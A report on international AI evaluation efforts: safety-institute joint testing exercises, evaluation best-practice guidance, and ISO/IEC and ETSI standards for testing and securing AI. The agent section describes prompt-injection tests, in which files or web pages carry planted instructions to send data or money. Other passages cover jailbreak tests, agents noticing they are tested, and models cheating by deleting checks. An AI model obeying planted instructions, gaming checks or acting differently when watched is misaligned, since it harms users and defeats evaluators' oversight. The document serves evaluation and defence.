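In the pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. One benchmark was GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, but their results differed by more than five percentage points. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) traced the gap to how each institute's software extracted the final answer from the model's response and to the limit on the response's length. After the teams fixed these, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4% and the British 94.8%.

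GSM8K's test set contains 1,319 problems, so the corrections turned about 83 wrong answers into right ones without any change to the model. The British and American teams reported margins of error of about half a point, but those margins cover only chance variation and would not have revealed a fault in the software.

The second benchmark, SQuAD2.0, tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the passage doesn't answer. Here the scores differed because the institutes prompted the model differently, not because of a bug. The UK institute gave the model basic instructions and no examples, and it scored 73.3 out of 100. Singapore's institute added four examples and got 77.5. The US institute asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent time refining its prompt, which brought the score to 82.7. The UK score is closer to what a casual user would get, and the US score is closer to the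 best the model can do.

Only the American institute ran the third benchmark, a knowledge test in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. The worked examples were all in English, which may have lowered the scores in other languages.

### Ten languages

Singapore led the second exercise. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports it in full. The United States is not listed as a participant in this exercise or the next.

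The institutes took English prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules) and translated them into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. A separate AI model judged each response for safety and relevance. Human annotators then reviewed the responses, and their verdict was used when they disagreed with the model.

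On average, the annotators accepted 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's. English was usually slightly ahead, with the other languages within about 10 to 15 points of it. But in the privacy category, English trailed the best other language by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other.

Both models were weakest against jailbreaking. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of them responded acceptably only about half the time. However, the testers put the standing instructions and the attack in a single message, whereas a real product normally keeps them separate. The models had no clear signal of which instructions took priority, so the test may overstate how easily the attack would work on a finished product.

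The AI judge disagreed with the human annotators on 18.9% of the Japanese responses, 15.0% of the Telugu and 10.6% of the Mandarin, but on 5% or less in four of the ten languages. The most common reason for disagreement was a response that gave a warning followed by harmful help. In one case, a user asked about running a DNA test on a lock of a named man's hair, and the model explained what condition the sample had to be in and advised consulting a professional. The judge accepted the answer because it contained a warning, while the human annotator rejected it because so much practical detail amounted to encouragement. The disagreement rate in Japanese was larger than the typical gap between languages, so grading by the judge alone could have created or hidden such a gap.

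Translation also caused problems. Canada's institute found that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested for a copyright violation, because the poem's copyright had expired in Canada. When testers asked in Telugu whether a man in Yokohama was someone's biological parent, the model switched to English and gave a garbled biography of the actress Reese Witherspoon. The reply disclosed no private information, but counting it as safe would reward a model for not understanding the question. The institutes added a "not applicable" label for such cases.

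The results come from a single run per language, and most languages had few annotators. The report gives the size of both models as 20 to 30 billion parameters, although the open-weight versions of Mistral Large have 123 billion. Anyone repeating the exercise would have to ask the institutes which model they used.

### Agents

The third exercise covered agents, which are models that plan a course of action and use software tools to carry it out. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes both parts of the exercise.

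Singapore led the work on data leakage and fraud. Each agent had simulated tools, such as email and banking functions, and faced three kinds of situation. In the first, the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. In the second, the request was innocent, but a file or web page the agent opened contained a planted instruction to send data or money to a stranger. In the third, an innocent request contained a trap, such as a password in one of the tweets the agent was asked to post.

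The larger model passed between 33% and 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one between 14% and 35%. Even the best of these results was below the result for the worst category in the previous exercise. This comparison needs care because the two exercises used different models and tasks, and because an agent could fail without causing harm, by refusing an innocent request or being unable to operate the tools. About 30% of the innocent tasks in English went wrong in execution.

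A model could also pass a test because it lacked the ability to fail it. On data leakage, the smaller model scored 8 points higher in Farsi than in English. Canada's institute concluded that the model was worse at following planted instructions in Farsi, and expects agents to become less safe in the language as they get better at it. France's institute found a single pass rate across all the situations extremely difficult to interpret and recommended reporting each situation separately.

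Automated grading was less reliable for agent tasks than it had been for chat. Depending on the language, one AI judge disagreed with the human graders on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. The UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* reports averages of about 23% and 28%. The AI judges were usually too lenient. When an agent began a harmful task and then stopped to ask for more details, the humans marked a fail, while some AI judges marked a pass because the agent had not completed the task.

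Some agents noticed that they were being tested. One was told to invent an identity and apply for a Social Security number. It complied, but described the task as an exercise with a fictional character. The annotators counted at least seven such cases in English. It is hard to tell what these agents would have done with a real application form.

For the cybersecurity part, Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office gave two open models 40 professional-level hacking puzzles from the Cybench benchmark and 79 from Intercode, changing one setting at a time. The choice of benchmark mattered most. With the standard prompt, the stronger model averaged about 68% on Intercode and 11% on Cybench. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process and write, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens, made almost no difference.

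Temperature controls how random a model's output is. Raising it from 0.55 to 1.15 cut Model E's average Intercode score by about 39% but barely changed Model F's. The report's closing recommendations swap the two labels, and the UK institute's summary repeats the mistake.

Faults in the test environment may also have affected the scores. A keyword search found signs of them, such as missing files and timeouts, in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. The instructions for one puzzle referred to encrypt.txt when the file was actually encrypt.py, and four out of ten attempts failed as a result. These faults make a model look less capable than it is. This is dangerous if a developer has promised extra safeguards above a certain level of hacking ability, because a model could reach that level without the safeguards being applied.

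### What the institutes agreed on

In February 2026, the Network published eight points of consensus from the San Diego meeting, which appear in the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The Network agreed that evaluators should decide beforehand what a test is for, describe their methods so that others can repeat them, and match the test settings to the purpose. They should check the quality of their results, for example by reading transcripts, and state how uncertain the results are. They should also report each evaluation separately, make the main findings clear to non-specialists, and consider different languages and cultures.

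Few scientists would object to any of this, and the statement sets no numbers, such as a minimum count of attempts or an acceptable rate of disagreement between graders. The five questions that the members left open reveal more:

- Should an evaluation start from a risk model, a theory of how the thing measured could lead to real harm?
- What should evaluators prioritise when money, time and staff are short?
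- Which methods and results should they share, and which should they keep back?
- How flexible should report templates be?
- How should they test a whole AI system and not only the model inside it?

The question about risk models matters most for the Seoul commitments, because company safety frameworks generally start from a risk model, a theory of how harm could occur. The institutes agreed that a good risk model ties a test to a concrete scenario, but not that every evaluation needs one, partly because many public benchmarks don't measure risk.

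Three members published their own answers in July, and the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises them. Canada argued for openness about methods but would withhold test data on weapons and cyberattacks, as well as successful jailbreaks. France advised evaluators to ask first which decision a result will inform, and to start with light tests that show whether deeper ones are worthwhile. Singapore wrote about testing whole systems.

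### The best-practice document of July 2026

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science released its first detailed guidance, *Best Practice*, the same month, when its members met in Seoul. *Best Practice* is for third-party evaluators, organisations that test models they did not build. It covers automated evaluations, in which software or another model grades the answers, and assumes that evaluators will use existing tests.

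Suppose a ministry hires a testing firm to find out which of two models answers questions about laboratory chemistry better. The firm first writes down the test's objective, because a ministry choosing an assistant for its chemists would need different questions and settings from one worried about poisoners.

The firm then defines the construct, the specific ability it wants to measure. "Answering graduate-level questions on chemical synthesis without looking anything up" is closer to what the guidance asks for than "chemistry", which is too vague. The firm also lists what it is leaving out, and it measures component skills separately because a model that misreads diagrams could otherwise appear to know little chemistry.

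To choose a benchmark, the firm surveys the public ones and reads some of their questions. It checks whether the test has become so easy that leading models all score about the same, whether there are enough varied questions, and whether the models might have seen the answers in training. Human scores on the same questions also help the firm interpret a model's score, since 10% could be a strong result on a very hard test.

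The next step is to set the protocol, which is the full set of rules for prompts, settings and scoring. The guidance distinguishes between how a model generates answers and how the firm grades them. Grading should be the same for both models. Prompts may differ if the aim is to measure each model's best performance, because a prompt that suits one model can hold the other back. The three SQuAD2.0 scores show how much results can vary when prompts differ.

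The number of attempts matters as much as the prompt. Imagine a test of 100 tasks. Model X solves 20 of them every time, another 40 on one attempt in five, and the remaining 40 never. Model Y always solves the same 35 and never solves the others. Their expected scores depend on the counting rule:

| A task counts as solved if the model succeeds in | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| A single attempt | 28% | 35% |
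| Most of five attempts | 22% | 35% |
| At least one of five attempts | 47% | 35% |
| At least one of ten attempts | 56% | 35% |

Model Y scores higher under the first two rules and Model X under the others. If a company had set its danger threshold at 50%, Model X would cross it only under the last rule. This example is invented, but real results also vary between attempts. In the Network's cybersecurity exercise, one model solved 49% of the Intercode tasks on some attempts but not on others, and the other model did so on 57%. A hospital that will act on a model's first answer should care about single attempts, while a hacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once. The guidance requires evaluators to choose a rule that suits what they are measuring and to report it, but it doesn't prescribe one, so two firms can both follow it and publish scores that aren't comparable.

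### Getting the best out of a model

Capability elicitation means adjusting prompts and settings until a test shows what a model can do. Testers who do too little of it underestimate the model, but if they tune too much on the same questions, they overestimate it because the prompt ends up fitted to those questions.

The guidance therefore recommends splitting the questions into three sets. The evaluator experiments by hand on two to five questions, tunes prompts and settings on 70–80%, and keeps the remaining 20–30% unseen for the final score. These percentages are a rule of thumb, according to a footnote, and they work badly on a small benchmark. Cybench has 40 tasks, so the final score would depend on 8 to 12 of them, and one task could change it by around ten percentage points.

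Evaluators should also record the temperature, how much reasoning the model may do, which company hosts it (the same model can have different abilities on different hosts) and whether its safeguards were on. If another model grades the answers, evaluators should compare a sample of its grades with human ones. Humans and AI judges often disagreed in the joint exercises, so this may be the most useful rule in the document, though it sets no limit on how much disagreement is acceptable.

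Evaluators debug throughout the process. They start with small runs, keep full logs and read the transcripts, especially of failures. They look for cheating, such as a model searching for the answers online or deleting a check that it can't pass. They also look for signs that the model has detected the test, although it can do so without leaving any sign in the transcript. They compare early results with the developer's published scores and investigate large differences. This comparison would have caught a fault like the one in Singapore's maths test. But evaluators who look for bugs only when their score is lower than the developer's will miss errors that inflate the score.

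### What the guidance leaves out

The document excludes most of the evidence that a developer needs for a pledge about severe risk. It does not cover red teaming, in which testers attack a model's safeguards, so it can't help anyone check whether those safeguards work. It leaves most tests of agents to other publications, although thresholds for cyberattack depend heavily on what a model can do with tools. It also excludes propensity tests, which look at how a model tends to behave when it has a choice, and human uplift studies, which compare what people achieve with and without a model. Several companies base their thresholds on "meaningful uplift", which a quiz can't measure directly.

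Interpretation of results is also excluded, though the members made it a priority in 2024. An evaluator can follow every step and report that a model scored 62% on a virology test, but still have no guidance on whether that score is alarming.

The narrow scope is defensible for a first document. New testing firms will probably begin with automated tests, and a clearly low score after testers have tried seriously to elicit a model's capabilities is some evidence that the model is far from dangerous. Such evidence is becoming harder to get for the strongest models, as Anthropic's inconclusive biology tests showed. The Network plans to address agents next.

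### Links to other rules

The guidance builds on NIST AI 800-2, a US draft on automated benchmark tests, and refers readers to it for detail at almost every step. It also cites Appendix 3 of the safety chapter in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires model evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. An evaluator could use much of the same method and many of the same records for an American client and for a company following the EU code.

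This overlap does not give the guidance legal force. The Network's members wrote it, nobody checks whether evaluators follow it, and there is no penalty for ignoring it. It is also not an international standard under trade law, because the Network has only ten members and ISO and IEC develop their AI testing standards separately.

Britain has assigned part of the measurement problem to its National Physical Laboratory, which is responsible for the country's measurement standards. The laboratory announced a Centre for AI Measurement in January and scheduled the official launch for 10 November (National Physical Laboratory, 2026). A contract notice on Find a Tender (2026), the government's procurement site, values the work at £10.5 million before tax over four years from April 2026. An earlier notice on the site specifies research on good practice and performance measures, with a focus on highly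 capable AI, and coordination with international partners.

Laboratories that make physical measurements routinely check for the kind of fault that affected the 2024 maths scores by measuring the same object, such as a reference weight, and comparing their readings. If the centre can set up regular comparisons like this for AI tests, accreditors will have a basis for judging AI testing laboratories.

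## ISO/IEC 42119-8: a national testing guide proposed as an international standard

Accreditors need a written method before they can judge an AI testing laboratory, and Singapore has offered one for chatbots and similar products. IMDA and Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), a press release from the two government agencies dated 20 April, presents ISO/IEC 42119-8 as the first international standard of its kind for testing generative AI. That description is premature, because in June ISO's catalogue still listed the document as a working group's draft, and as a Technical Specification rather than a full International Standard.

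### From a national toolkit to SC 42

According to the press release, 42119-8 builds on three testing tools Singapore already had. AI Verify is a software toolkit that companies use to test their systems against a set of governance principles. The Starter Kit for Testing of LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability covers products built on large language models, and the Global AI Assurance Sandbox lets companies try out independent testing. A buyer in Brazil who has no particular reason to trust a Singaporean method might trust one that dozens of countries have approved.

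BSI's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, the copy of the proposal that Britain's standards body posted for public comment, argues that the project is needed because testers use a patchwork of methods and developers are asking for common ones, so that results can be reproduced and compared. As examples of good practice, the proposal cites the safety institutes' joint tests of November 2024 and February 2025 and two open-source testing tools, Singapore's Moonshot and the British institute's Inspect. Some of the institutes' work has therefore reached ISO and IEC, although the Network did not submit it.

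The document covers "prompt-based text-to-text" systems, which reply in text to what a user types. It describes two main ways to assess their quality, which the proposal defines as including safety. In benchmarking, testers ask the system a fixed list of questions and score the answers against a target set in advance. In red teaming, people or other models write prompts intended to make the system fail. A bank could benchmark its customer chatbot with a thousand questions about fees, then ask a red team to try to make it reveal another customer's balance.

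The proposal limits red teaming to attacks made through prompts. It leaves out data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the training data, and model inversion, which reconstructs private training data from a model's responses. The stated reason is that governments and industry mostly use prompts today.

The proposal also rules out specific numbers, such as a minimum number of prompts, which makes results harder to compare. Suppose two laboratories test the bank's chatbot, one with 50 prompts and the other with 3,000, and neither gets a harmful answer. If both drew their prompts at random from real conversations, the first could say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate was below about 6%, while the second could say it was below about 0.1%. For a chatbot that handles 10,000 conversations a day, those limits would allow up to about 600 harmful answers a day in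 the first case and about ten in the second. Red teamers choose their prompts deliberately, so their results don't allow even this calculation. Both laboratories could follow the specification and report "no harmful answers found". Requiring them to report how many prompts they used would help a good deal, and the proposal would allow such a rule.

### The rest of the series

Part 8 belongs to a series on testing AI and is the only one of these four parts specifically about generative AI.

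| Part | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 42119-2 | Applying established software-testing standards to AI | Published after a final vote that closed on 4 August 2025 |
| 42119-3 | Verification and validation, including formal proofs and simulation | At the publication stage, but not in an April 2026 list of published documents |
| 42119-7 | Red teaming for any kind of AI system | Registered as a project on 15 April 2025 |
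| 42119-8 | Quality of text-to-text generative AI | Working-group draft in June 2026 |

In the 34-page final draft of part 2 (ISO/IEC, 2025), testers first identify what could go wrong in a system and then choose techniques to match. The draft applies equally to fraud detectors and chatbots. An edited version from May 2025 already lists part 8 in the series, so the project was at least 11 months old when Singapore announced it.

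Part 7 covers how to plan, carry out and document a red-teaming exercise, according to the catalogue entry of the Serbian standards body ISS, *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*. Part 8 builds on part 7 and on ISO/IEC 23282, another SC 42 project, about evaluating language-processing systems. Neither was finished when Singapore drafted its proposal, so the editors of part 8 have to coordinate with both projects, whose texts may still change, to avoid contradicting them.

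### What a Technical Specification is

ISO and IEC use a Technical Specification, which ranks below a full standard, for subjects that are still developing. Like a full standard, it can contain requirements, and a law can refer to it. The cover of the part 2 draft carries a warning that drafts may become "standards to which reference may be made in national regulations".

A Technical Specification differs from a full International Standard mainly in who has to approve it. It skips the vote of all national bodies and needs only two-thirds of the committee's participating members who vote. ISO also reviews it sooner, normally after three years instead of five. This makes it a sensible choice for generative AI, but gives the result less authority. A government that wanted to ignore 42119-8 could point out that ISO and IEC considered the subject unsettled. It might also argue this in a WTO dispute,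 where the status of Technical Specifications is less certain than that of full standards.

| Stage | Full International Standard | Technical Specification | An SC 42 example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Vote of participating members, normally 12 weeks | The same | TS 25566: 29 October 2024 to 22 January 2025 |
| Preparation | A working group writes the draft, with no fixed length | The same | Part 8, in June 2026 |
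| Committee | At least eight weeks for comments | The committee may hold a comment round | |
| Enquiry | 12-week vote of all national bodies | None | |
| Approval | Two-month vote if the text needed technical changes | Vote of participating members | Part 2: 9 June to 4 August 2025 |
| Publication | ISO and IEC edit and release the text | The same | Part 2 |

The dates for the proposal vote come from ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *New Work Item Proposal (NP)* (2024). ISO/IEC JTC 1's *2026 Q2 Newsletter* (2026) announced that a single rulebook for ISO and IEC would replace their partly different rules from 5 October 2026.

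Voting takes up less than half of the time. In a list of new projects, ISO (2026) allows 18 to 36 months for Technical Specifications in fields from road transport to carbon storage. SC 42's testing projects have taken longer. According to the committee's history (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024), it was discussing a joint project on AI testing with SC 7, the software-engineering committee, in April 2021. The final vote on part 2 closed more than four years later. In April 2022, SC 42 agreed to launch a vote on a verification and validation project, which apparently became part 3. ChatGPT came out seven months after that decision, and part 3 was still not on the list of published documents four years after it.

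Once 42119-8 is published, the ISO/IEC procedure will not require anyone to use it, and will not check whether testers who claim to follow it do so. An accreditor could use it to assess laboratories, and a buyer could write it into a contract. Even then, they could use it to judge only whether the testing met the standard, not whether a chatbot passed, because 42119-8 sets no pass mark.

### Do process standards age more slowly?

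The final vote alone on part 2 of ISO/IEC 42119 took eight weeks. By comparison, Google DeepMind's model release on 18 November 2026 was its fourth in seven weeks, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 30 November, Anthropic announced a training delay of at least six weeks.

Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, told a panel of standards leaders in July 2025 that the typical cycle for developing standards was "not fit for purpose for what AI needs". In Digital Watch's report and transcript of the event, *High-level AI Standards panel* (2025), the president of ISO agrees with his call for closer cooperation, but nobody proposes a shorter timetable.

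The usual reply, which is partly right, is that a standard for a testing process doesn't need to keep up with models because good testing practice changes slowly. Part 2 builds on a series of software-testing standards whose first parts appeared in 2013, long before today's chatbots, and their advice to plan a test, document it and choose techniques to fit the risk still holds. Benchmarks become outdated much faster. When the safety institutes ran their school maths test in November 2024, a model could already get about 95% of it right, which left little room to show that a later model was better. A standard that named that benchmark would have needed revision almost as soon as it was published.

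The industry makes a similar argument. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) argues that a general-purpose model's capabilities and risks are hard to specify in advance, which makes it much harder to set suitable testing requirements. The Forum represents large developers, who have an interest in flexible rules, but the difficulty it describes is real.

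However, the scope of a process standard can quickly become outdated. Part 8 covers systems that turn text into text, but the safety institutes were already testing agents with email and banking tools in July 2025. A tester could use part 8 to check what an agent writes, but little in its scope addresses what the agent does with someone's bank account. The decision to cover only prompt attacks can become outdated too, because it is based on what red teams mostly do today.

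If the standard leaves out numbers, each laboratory or customer has to choose its own, and those will go out of date as fast as the models do. So the reply is right about method but doesn't help much with coverage or thresholds. SC 42 could reduce the coverage problem by revising the standard early, since it can start a revision at any time and doesn't have to wait for the three-year review.

### Who is in the room

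SC 42 dates from 2017. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) runs its secretariat, and its first chair, the American Wael William Diab, is due to serve until the end of 2027. In August 2024 the subcommittee had 39 participating and 26 observing member countries. About a third of the members are developing countries, according to ISO's president.

Those countries are less well represented among the people who lead the drafting. In November 2024, SC 42 and its partner committees had 13 posts for conveners, who lead the working groups. Experts from China and South Africa held one each, and experts from rich countries held the other 11. British experts held both posts in the joint group responsible for testing.

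Drafting matters because the committee has usually settled its disagreements before it votes. At its October 2024 meeting in Versailles, it adopted 34 resolutions, unanimously unless otherwise noted, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024).

Companies can't vote, but they send experts through national committees, and some help run those committees. INCITS's *AI*, the web page of the American committee that prepares US positions for SC 42, lists officers from Google, Microsoft, Accenture and a smaller firm, CertientAI. In India, BIS's *List of Experts registered in sub-groups of JTC 1/SC 42* includes academics, staff of the non-profit Wadhwani AI and someone registered in a personal capacity. Officials had marked some of these experts as not responding, so a country with a seat and a list of experts can still contribute little to a draft.

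Safety institutes also have to go through their national standards body, either by advising it or by getting it to nominate one of their staff to a working group.

International organisations can take part as liaisons, which see documents and join discussions but don't vote. In November 2024, SC 42 had 19 liaisons at committee level and two that took part only in working groups. ISO's current list has 26 at committee level and three in working groups only. It includes the OECD, Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation and the Society of Motion Picture and Television Engineers. The European Commission, which houses the EU AI Office, is also listed, but no safety institute is listed under its own name. Neither the Network nor the Frontier Model Forum is on the list.

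One of the liaisons, MLCommons, has been particularly active on testing. This non-profit consortium builds AI benchmarks, and it reports that parts 2 and 3 of the 42119 series cite them as examples. It is also helping to write part 8, including the guidance on what makes a benchmark good. It explains its participation by quoting the saying that "standards are made by those in the room." MLCommons has years of practical experience with benchmark quality and publishes its methods, but it also has a stake in the guidance because it produces its own safety benchmark, AILuminate.

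### Three models for the safety institutes

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, a 2024 policy brief, examines how the institutes could take part in setting these standards. It argues that they have technical expertise, international contacts and the credibility of a government body, while standards organisations mostly lack deep knowledge of AI and are at risk of capture by industry. It compares three groups of countries on how quickly they could respond to new developments, how widely others would accept the results, and how much expertise they would have.

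| Group | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the Seoul Declaration | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds, testing methods |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Incident response, a basic level of safety |
| All members of SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Terminology, interfaces between systems |

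The brief treats these approaches as compatible. For example, allied institutes could quickly agree on a method among themselves, then submit it to SC 42 to make it an international standard.

The first group now partly exists as the Network, which has published guidance on automated testing. It has not produced safety thresholds, which the brief gave as its example of what such a group should do best. The brief assumed that countries with similar values would agree on thresholds more easily, but the members' governments had different priorities.

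The second model has made no visible progress. The brief expressed hope that preparations for the Paris summit of February 2025 would give the model political backing. The United States refused to sign the Paris statement, and China is not in the Network. The two countries do meet in SC 42, which has dozens of members.

Singapore's proposal is closest to the third model. The important difference is that Singapore took testing straight to the full committee, whereas the brief assigned it to the small group of allies and predicted that the full committee would be best at vocabulary and interfaces. Singapore's choice looks like a reasonable bet. The low mark for expertise seems too harsh for a project that can draw on MLCommons and on Singapore's own testing programme, though the low mark for responsiveness looks about right.

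### The Seoul Statement and the standards database

The standards bodies held their own summit, the International AI Standards Summit, in Seoul on 2 and 3 December 2025. More than 300 people from 65 countries were due to attend, according to ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025). At the summit, ISO, IEC and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, issued a Seoul Statement, which is unrelated to the Seoul Declaration that governments signed in 2024.

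The three bodies made four commitments:

1. to take account of social as well as technical questions when they develop standards;
2. to deepen their understanding of how standards and human rights affect each other;
3. to strengthen an inclusive community that develops and applies AI standards;
4. to work more closely with public and private partners on training and capacity building.

For 42119-8, the first commitment would mean asking whose idea of a harmful answer the graders use. The safety institutes' tests in ten languages showed that the choice can change the result. But the commitments are too general for anyone to show that a body has broken them. None sets a deadline, starts a project or addresses how long standards take to develop.

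ITU, ISO and IEC launched the AI Standards Exchange Database on 11 July 2025 with IEEE, a US-based engineering association, and other partners, in response to the UN's Global Digital Compact. It opened with more than 700 AI standards and technical reports, both published and in development, which users can filter by industry. A steering committee of the contributing bodies oversees the database. At the launch, presenters searched for health standards and found three from IEEE.

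The database should make it easier to notice when two committees are working on the same thing. Gill had complained at the same event that governments and companies were confused by the number of standards, some of which might overlap. They still won't be able to tell from a search which of two overlapping documents is better, and reading both can be expensive. ISO and IEC charge for most of their standards because they rely on sales for income.

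### Severe risks

Very little of what SC 42 has published bears directly on the dangers that the 2023 and 2024 summits focused on. iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42*, a bookseller's catalogue of the committee's documents, listed 45 in April 2026. The scopes it describes cover subjects such as data quality, bias and environmental impact, and none mentions frontier models. A specification on the "controllability" of AI systems covers how an operator can observe a system's state and take over control. This is useful for a self-driving vehicle, but the specification contains little about models that try to evade oversight. An earlier report on trustworthiness expressly excludes levels of trustworthiness.

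The generative AI projects under way deal with more everyday harms. The proposal for 42119-8 lists false answers, toxic content, misinformation, bias and leaks of sensitive data. It also names a related project, ISO/IEC 25568, on addressing risks in generative AI. Genorma's *ISO/IEC NP TS 25568* gives 30 October 2024 as the date voting on that project opened. ISO's *New Work Item Proposal (NP)*, apparently the form for the same project, mentions copyright infringement and prompt attacks. Xinhua's *我国牵头推动全球首个生成式人工智能治理国际标准提案* (2026) appears to cover the same text, which it describes as a China-led effort against deepfakes and model poisoning. In late November 2026, 25 months after the vote opened, the Chinese state news agency still called the text a proposal and described it as the first of its kind in the world.

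None of these documents contains an agreed way to test whether an AI system will help with biological weapons. The problems they do cover are real, and far more people will encounter a chatbot that invents a medical dose than one that helps build a weapon.

The closest work has started in the United States. In June 2026, ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited companies, officials, academics and civil society groups to help write INCITS 594, a framework for managing risks unique to frontier AI, such as advanced cyber and biological threats. Chris Meserole, the head of the Frontier Model Forum, endorsed the project, so the developers who stayed off SC 42's liaison list have found a committee that suits them better. That committee's parent body also prepares American positions for SC 42, which gives the framework an obvious path to ISO and IEC. Work there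 would have to start with a 12-week vote on whether to take up the project.

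## The UK's AI cyber security code and its adoption by ETSI

The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) turned a British government code on AI security into a technical specification in 74 days, and made it a European standard less than eight months later. By comparison, SC 42 has spent years on its AI testing standards. ETSI is one of three standards bodies that the EU officially recognises, alongside CEN and CENELEC.

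The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) covers how organisations should protect AI systems from attackers, such as people who insert malicious examples into training data or hide instructions in a web page that a model will read.

### From guidelines to a European standard

The UK government's *Call for Views on the Cyber Security of AI* presented a draft code and proposed taking it to a global standards organisation. The draft built on guidelines from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and its American counterpart.

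| Date | Text | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Guidelines for secure AI system development | The two agencies published them, with 19 international partners endorsing |
| 15 May to 9 August 2024 | Draft code, 12 principles | The government consulted on it |
| 31 January 2025 | Code of practice, 13 principles | The government published it |
| 15 April 2025 | TS 104 223, version 1.1.1 | ETSI completed the specification |
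| 8 September to 8 December 2025 | Draft standard, version 2.0.0 | National standards bodies reviewed it and voted |
| December 2025 | EN 304 223, version 2.1.1 | ETSI adopted the standard on 8 December and published it |

The UK's *Government response to the Call for Views on the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) explains that officials chose ETSI because industry has a key role in it, its standards are free and its process is "usually fast".

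ETSI can publish a technical specification once the responsible committee approves it. A European standard, or EN, also needs approval from national standards bodies. According to ETSI's *A world first* (2026), bodies from more than 30 European countries gathered comments from industry, government and universities. ETSI held the consultation and the vote within three months and adopted the standard on the last day of that period.

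The national bodies then had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the EN as their own standard and withdraw any conflicting national standards. The standard remains voluntary for companies.

### How the text is built

ETSI's final text, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), divides the life of an AI system into five phases and sets out 72 numbered provisions under 13 principles. A company that claims to follow the standard must meet every provision worded with "shall", while those worded with "should" are recommendations.

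| Phase | Principles | Provisions | Containing a "shall" | Example of a requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 1–4 | 26 | 18 | Assess security risks when deciding whether to build a system |
| Development | 5–9 | 31 | 22 | Keep an inventory of models, data and other assets |
| Deployment | 10 | 5 | 4 | Tell users how the system will use and store their data |
| Maintenance | 11–12 | 8 | 3 | Provide security updates where possible |
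| End of life | 13 | 2 | 2 | Securely delete data when retiring a model |

Most provisions name the role that has to act. Suppose a hospital buys a chatbot that books appointments and answers health questions. The firm that built it is the Developer and the hospital is the System Operator. Whoever controls access to the patient records it uses is a Data Custodian, and the patients are End-users. If the hospital adapts the model itself, it also takes on the duties of a Developer. A fifth group, Affected Entities, covers people and technologies that don't use the system but are affected by it.

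Both the firm and the hospital have to test the chatbot before patients use it. They "should" use independent security testers, but they can conform without them.

The requirements are unevenly spread. All six provisions on the supply chain contain a "shall", compared with two of the six on testing, one of the five on human responsibility and one of the four on monitoring. For instance, the hospital must log what the system and its users do, but the standard only recommends analysing the logs for signs of an attack.

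### Principle 8 from draft to standard

Principle 8, on documentation, shows how little the text changed after it left the government.

The largest changes came during the 2024 consultation. The draft recommended cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from a file. If anyone alters the file, its hash changes. Respondents wanted developers to release the hashes so customers could check that a model was authentic. The government agreed and changed "should" to "shall".

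The code published in January 2025 also requires developers to record where they got any public training data. If someone later finds that an attacker tampered with a web page, the developer can check whether it trained on that page. In practice, this check requires the page's address and the date it was copied, which the code only recommends recording. A developer could meet the requirement with a vaguer record and still be unable to check.

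In April, ETSI shortened the principle's title from "Document your data, models and prompts" to "Document data, models and prompts". It also dropped Microsoft from the published sources behind the code. It listed 21 outside documents as "necessary for the application" of the specification, including a beta version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and a playbook from the US health department. Taken literally, this list would have made it very hard to say what conformance involved.

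The EN lists the same 21 documents as background reading that isn't required for conformance. This was probably ETSI's most useful correction. ETSI changed only one word in the provisions under Principle 8, so that developers "can", rather than "may", share their log of changes to system prompts (the standing instructions given to a model). The meaning is the same, because the code defined "may" as indicating that something is possible.

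The EN also keeps the other 12 principles almost word for word, including some apparent mistakes. The government announced that continuous monitoring of infrastructure had become a "shall", but both the code and the EN use "should". The EN still explains one of its definitions by referring to "the voluntary Code". It defines Affected Entities as those "not directly affected" by AI systems, which presumably means indirectly affected.

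### Why it was quick

ETSI started with a nearly finished text. The government had already collected 123 responses, revised the principles and added a scope and glossary to bring the code closer to the form of a standard. It had also commissioned an implementation guide, which went to ETSI with the code. The process took about 25 months from the 2023 guidelines, and most of the argument over substance happened before ETSI received the text.

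The government kept the code limited to cyber security. Half of those who answered a question about missing provisions wanted additions, and many of their suggestions concerned ethics, bias or safety. The government rejected these suggestions as out of scope, and in one provision it replaced the word "safety" with "security".

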